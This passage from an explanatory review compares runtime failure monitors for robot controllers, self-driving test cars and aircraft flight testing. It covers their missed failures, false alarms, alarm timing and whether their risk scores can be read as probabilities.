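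| | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 150 | 150 |
| Failures | 75 | 60 |
| Missed failures | 13 (17%) | 9 (15%) |
| False alarms | 21 (28%) | 3 (3%) |
| Alarms followed by failure | 62 of 83 (75%) | 51 of 54 (94%) |
| Runs without an alarm that failed | 13 of 67 (19%) | 9 of 96 (9%) |

Limiting false alarms to 15% for each part allows up to 30% for the two together, because the parts can raise false alarms in different runs. For OpenVLA, the false alarm rate came close to 30%. Requiring both parts to raise an alarm, as FIPER does with its two signs, would have reduced the false alarms from 21 to 6 but raised the missed failures from 13 to 34.

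The last two rows come close to giving a probability of safety. Under π0, 91% of runs without an alarm were safe, compared with 6% of runs with one. These figures need correcting because 40% of the test runs failed, whereas Liu and colleagues report an overall success rate of 80.4% for π0. At the corresponding failure rate of 19.6%, 96% of runs without an alarm and 14% of runs with one would be safe.

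An operator still couldn't use the 96% during a run, because a run can't be counted as alarm-free until it ends. Engineers would have to count separately for each step, for example how many of the runs that reach step 200 without an alarm later fail.

### How much the forecast contributes

The benefit of the forecast is less certain than that of the monitor as a whole. Liu and colleagues score monitors mainly by time-weighted accuracy, which gives less credit for catching a failure when the alarm comes later. On OpenVLA, the detector alone scored 0.671, the predictor alone 0.683, and both together 0.701. The scores of the separate parts varied by 0.007 to 0.021 between training runs, so the predictor's advantage over the detector could be due to chance.

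To test whether the planned movements matter, the researchers trained a predictor with zeros in place of the movements. Its score fell to 0.520. But the detector scores 0.671 using the same images and no movements, so much of the drop probably comes from a problem in training rather than from the missing information.

In a second test, the trained predictor's score fell from 0.683 to 0.618 when it received the movements from another run of the same task. The drop shows that the predictor uses the movements, but mismatched images and movements are also unlike anything in its training data, which could lower the score by itself.

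Forecasting further ahead made little difference with π0. Forecasts of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30 control steps all scored between 0.736 and 0.755. Ten steps scored highest, and 20 and 30 steps scored slightly lower than one. OpenVLA plans only one step at a time, and the scene hardly changes during that step. Any benefit from forecasting with OpenVLA may come from detecting movements that look wrong for the current image, rather than from predicting their outcome.

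### The same monitors on the same runs

Liu and colleagues also ran several other monitors on their recordings, including FIPER and two more from 2025, SAFE and FAIL-Detect. SAFE, by Qiao Gu and colleagues, learns from successful and failed runs, but its input is the internal activity of the controller's network. FAIL-Detect, by Chen Xu and colleagues, learns only from successful runs. It trains a network to turn observations from those runs into normally distributed random noise, and flags an observation as suspicious if the network's output lies far from the centre of that distribution.

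The real tests used a robot with two arms and three cameras, and 40 test runs for each of three tasks. ReAP recorded its alarms without stopping the robot, so every run continued to its natural end and the fallback hid no outcomes. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without a false alarm:

| Monitor | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking up cubes |
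|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | 0.713 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| SAFE | 0.688 | 0.892 | 0.681 |
| FAIL-Detect | 0.650 | 0.893 | 0.632 |
| FIPER | 0.513 | 0.759 | 0.800 |

Random guessing would score 0.5. If the controllers failed as often in the tests as they did overall, the tests included 16 failures for the cloth, 10 for the plates and 20 for the cubes. Each of ReAP's values would then have a typical error of 0.05 to 0.07. ReAP's lead over SAFE in the first two tasks is well within that error, even if comparing the monitors on identical runs reduces it somewhat.

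FIPER did no better than chance on the cloth task but tied for first on the cube task. In tests by Römer and colleagues, its balanced accuracy was 0.85 for the rope and 0.96 for the chair. Its accuracy on one task is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another. FAIL-Detect also varied, catching 54% of the failures with the rope and all of them with the chair.

The comparison with SAFE depends on how SAFE was trained. SAFE normally labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, but Liu and colleagues used a label that rises from 0 at the start of the run to 1 at the end. In the OpenVLA simulation, this change lowered SAFE's balanced accuracy from 0.797 to 0.687, while ReAP reached 0.770. With its original labels, SAFE was more accurate than ReAP, but its average alarm came after 92.5% of the run, compared with 33% for ReAP. These averages count a missed failure as an alarm at the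 end of the run.

ReAP was less reliable outside its training data. When Liu and colleagues trained it on seven of the ten simulated tasks and tested it on the other three, its balanced accuracy was 0.677, even though they set the thresholds on successful runs of the new tasks. SAFE scored 0.653 on the same three tasks, a difference smaller than the 0.07 variation between ReAP's training runs. Monitors transferred better from the OpenVLA controller to π0 than from π0 to OpenVLA. A monitor trained on OpenVLA reached 0.818 on π0, compared with 0.865 for one trained on π0. On OpenVLA, a monitor trained on π0 reached 0.676, compared with 0.770 for one trained on OpenVLA.

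### Prediction and detection

The alarm times above are measured from the start of the run, not from the mistake, so they don't show whether a monitor predicted a failure or only detected it after it happened. To count as a prediction, an alarm has to come before the failure, for example while a cup is slipping from the robot's grip but hasn't yet dropped. In a run that allows 70 decisions, an alarm after 23 decisions is late if the arm dropped the rope after 15.

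Liu and colleagues therefore estimated when each simulated failure began. A vision-language model looked at frames from the whole run and marked an approximate starting point, then refined it using frames close to that point. The failed runs are 535 frames long, so the published averages convert to these times:

| Monitor | OpenVLA, failures caught of 75 | OpenVLA, average alarm | π0, failures caught of 60 | π0, average alarm |
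|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | 61 | 43 frames before | 47 | 24 frames before |
| SAFE | 37 | 27 frames after | 51 | 10 frames after |
| FAIL-Detect | 23 | 40 frames after | 51 | 52 frames after |
| FIPER | 51 | 261 frames after | 51 | 95 frames after |

Of the four monitors, only ReAP raised its alarms before the failure began, on average, but it caught fewer of π0's failures than the others did. The averages cover only the caught failures, and some of ReAP's alarms may still have come too late to help. The model that marked when each failure began can make mistakes, although these should affect all four monitors similarly.

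FIPER's long delay on OpenVLA is partly due to the test setup. OpenVLA always produces the same movement for the same image, so the researchers had to add artificial variation for FIPER to measure. The delay was still 95 frames on π0, whose movements do vary randomly.

A monitor must also compute its alarm quickly enough for the robot to respond. On the same graphics processor, ReAP's detector took about 10 milliseconds per evaluation and its predictor took 81 milliseconds, which includes the controller's own calculation. FIPER took 225 milliseconds because it samples many plans.

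### Why these scores are not failure probabilities

ReAP's risk score lies between 0 and 1, but it is not designed to equal the probability of failure. In training, every moment of a successful run has the label 0, and a moment in a failed run has the label

t / (T − 1),

where t is the current step and T is the length of the run. Suppose an arm has dropped a plate and can't pick it up again. Failure is certain, but halfway through the run the label is only 0.5, and a tenth of the way through it is 0.1. A network that learned the labels perfectly would report a risk of 0.1 for a failure that was already certain.

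Without weighting, the ideal score is the probability of failure multiplied by the fraction of the run that has passed. A score of 0.2 could therefore mean a 40% risk of failure halfway through the run or a 20% risk near the end. Liu and colleagues weight successful and failed moments differently in training, which shifts the scores in the same way as rebalancing the data.

If every failed run lasts until the same time limit, engineers could undo the weighting by dividing the score by the elapsed fraction of the run. This would be unreliable near the start, when both numbers are very small. Recalibrating the scores against outcomes, separately for each stage of the run, is probably safer.

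In SAFE's results, the rising label led to much earlier alarms at the thresholds tested than labelling every moment of a failed run with 1. Labelling every moment with 1 would be better for estimating a probability, however. Engineers who want both early alarms and a probability could train a separate output for each.

FIPER's scores are even further from being probabilities, since they measure unfamiliarity and scatter and have no natural upper limit. Römer et al. and Liu et al. both judge their monitors by the accuracy and timing of alarms, not calibration.

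In 2025, Thomas Zollo and Richard Zemel studied the calibration of vision-language-action models by comparing the models' confidence with how often they completed their tasks. Averaging the confidence over several wordings of the same instruction improved calibration, and the confidence was often most reliable after the robot had made some progress. The alarm studies leave out this comparison, although a controller's confidence in its movements is not the same as a monitor's forecast of safety.

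### Cars and driver takeovers

Road tests rarely produce crashes, so researchers have used driver takeovers as a substitute. Christopher Kuhn and colleagues (2020) trained a predictor on about 2,500 takeovers from BMW test drives. It used the car's recorded state and camera images and could predict a takeover up to seven seconds ahead with about 85% accuracy.

That accuracy doesn't measure how likely a takeover is after a warning. Suppose the predictor is right in 85% of the windows that end in a takeover and in 85% of those that don't, and that one window in 1,000 ends in a takeover. Among a million windows, it would give 850 correct warnings and about 150,000 false ones, so a takeover would follow fewer than 1% of its warnings.

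A takeover also doesn't always mean that the car would have failed. A cautious driver takes over in many situations that the car would have handled, and a company may require drivers to take over before every building site. An inattentive driver may fail to take over in a dangerous situation that the car then gets through by luck. The predictor therefore learns the test drivers' habits as well as the car's limits, and its warnings can become wrong when the drivers change.

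Even a perfectly calibrated takeover probability can be far from the failure probability. Suppose that a predictor correctly reports a 5% chance of a takeover in each window, that one takeover in ten prevents a failure, and that the driver overlooks a failure in another 0.1% of windows. Without the driver, the car would fail in 0.6% of windows. To estimate how many takeovers prevent a failure, engineers have to judge what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, usually with a simulator.

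In 2020, Andrea Stocco, Paolo Tonella and colleagues tested a monitor in a driving simulator, where researchers can let the car crash. The monitor learns to reconstruct images from normal driving and raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. It predicted 77% of misbehaviours, up to six seconds ahead. It detects unfamiliar images, and its alarm threshold depends on how well it reconstructs normal ones, not on how often the car fails.

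Stocco and Tonella later compared a small physical car with a detailed simulation of it. Some test results carried over, and for some kinds of test the controller's uncertainty in the simulator helped predict what the physical car would do. But important differences remained, so a monitor calibrated in a simulator needs at least a check on the real car before anyone relies on its probabilities.

The small donkey car is an exception among these cars because Mao and colleagues compared its reported probabilities with observed outcomes. No robotaxi operator appears to have published such a comparison for a monitor in its vehicles. Waymo's mileage and crash counts describe the safety of the whole service, but they don't show whether the vehicles predicted which moments would be dangerous.

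### Aircraft

Early work on aircraft checked rules instead of calculating probabilities. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) presents a monitor for an aircraft that taxis by camera. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centre line and its heading. One of the monitor's rules raises an alarm if the heading is wrong by more than 10 degrees for longer than 10 seconds. A switch can then hand control to a simpler system, stop the aircraft or contact a remote operator.

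The researchers used a flight simulator to choose the limits for such rules. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet of the centre line, while about half stayed within 40 feet. Runs that started left of the line succeeded much more often than those that started right of it, possibly because of a gap in the training images or a badly placed camera. The monitoring software can also calculate probabilities, but the researchers did not use this feature.

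The monitor in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) gives a warning a quarter of a second before a violation. Test pilots fly demanding manoeuvres to measure how a new aircraft behaves, so some of its characteristics are still unknown. In the example, the pilot pushes the rudder to one side for one second, then to the other for one second. The flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches half that of gravity.

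The monitor learns from simulated flights in which the unknown characteristics vary at random:

1. Engineers simulate flights until 50 have become unsafe, and keep the safe flights as well.
2. They fit a linear formula that predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead from its last three measurements, which are 0.05 seconds apart.
3. They apply the formula to each unsafe flight at the moment a quarter of a second before the violation, and to moments from the safe flights. This gives a set of unsafe points and a set of safe ones.
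4. For a new prediction, the monitor calculates the squared distance to the nearest unsafe point minus the squared distance to the nearest safe point. A low score means danger.

To set the threshold, engineers calculate the same score for each of the 50 unsafe points, leaving that point out of the calculation. If they accept a 10% chance of missing a violation, the usual conformal rule sets the threshold at the 46th lowest score, and the monitor alerts the pilot when the current score is at or below it. If the real flight is exchangeable with the simulated ones and becomes unsafe, the monitor has at most a 10% chance of failing to alert the pilot in time.

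The 10% is an average over possible sets of 50 flights. If the method varies as much as ordinary split conformal prediction, the true rate for one set could easily be from 3% to 19%.

Feldman and colleagues trained the monitor on ten different sets of simulated flights and tested it on 500 more. Over the range of limits they tried, the share of missed violations stayed below the chosen limit and the monitor left most safe flights undisturbed. A simpler monitor that used the same linear prediction but checked only the predicted sideways acceleration left even more safe flights undisturbed. The nearest-point method is meant for cases where engineers can't write the safety rule as a formula, such as limits that depend on a long structural calculation.

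The pilot sees a p-value between 0 and 1, which the paper describes as a measure of risk. A value of 0.10 means that about one in ten of the unsafe simulated flights looked at least as safe as the current one. With 50 unsafe flights, the value can't fall below 1/51, or about 0.02, even if the aircraft is in no danger. A value of 1 means that the situation looks worse than every unsafe example, but a violation still isn't certain. The probability of a violation also depends on the share of flights that become unsafe, which the p-value leaves out.

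All of these flights were simulated, and the guarantee applies to a real aircraft only if its characteristics are like a random draw from the simulated range. This is a strong assumption, because engineers run test flights when they don't know those characteristics well. The simulator also uses linear equations and one fixed sequence of rudder movements, while a real pilot's movements vary. A quarter of a second is roughly how long a person takes to react to a simple signal, which leaves little or no time for the aircraft to respond.

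### Which studies tested calibration

| Study | System | Test | Missed failures | False alarms | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues | Three simulated robot tasks | 1,500 runs, about 800 failures | 2% to 25% | 38% to 56% | Alarms |
| Römer and colleagues | Two real robots | 40 runs, about 17 failures | 0% | 7% and 30% | Alarms |
| Liu and colleagues | Simulated arm, two controllers | 300 runs, 135 failures | 15% and 17% | 3% and 28% | Alarms |
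| Liu and colleagues | Real two-armed robot | 120 runs | Balanced accuracy of 0.71 to 0.90 | Included in balanced accuracy | Alarms |
| Zollo and Zemel | Vision-language-action models | Robot tasks | Not an alarm study | Not an alarm study | Calibration of confidence |
| Kuhn and colleagues | Cars with test drivers | About 2,500 takeovers | Accuracy of about 85% | Included in accuracy | Prediction of takeovers |
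| Mao and colleagues | Small physical car | Over 10,000 labelled images in all data sets | 26% to 43% | Included in F1 score | Calibration (ECE of 0.029 to 0.075) and labels |
| Feldman and colleagues | Simulated test flights | 500 flights | Below the chosen limit | Few over most limits | Alarms, against a limit on missed failures |
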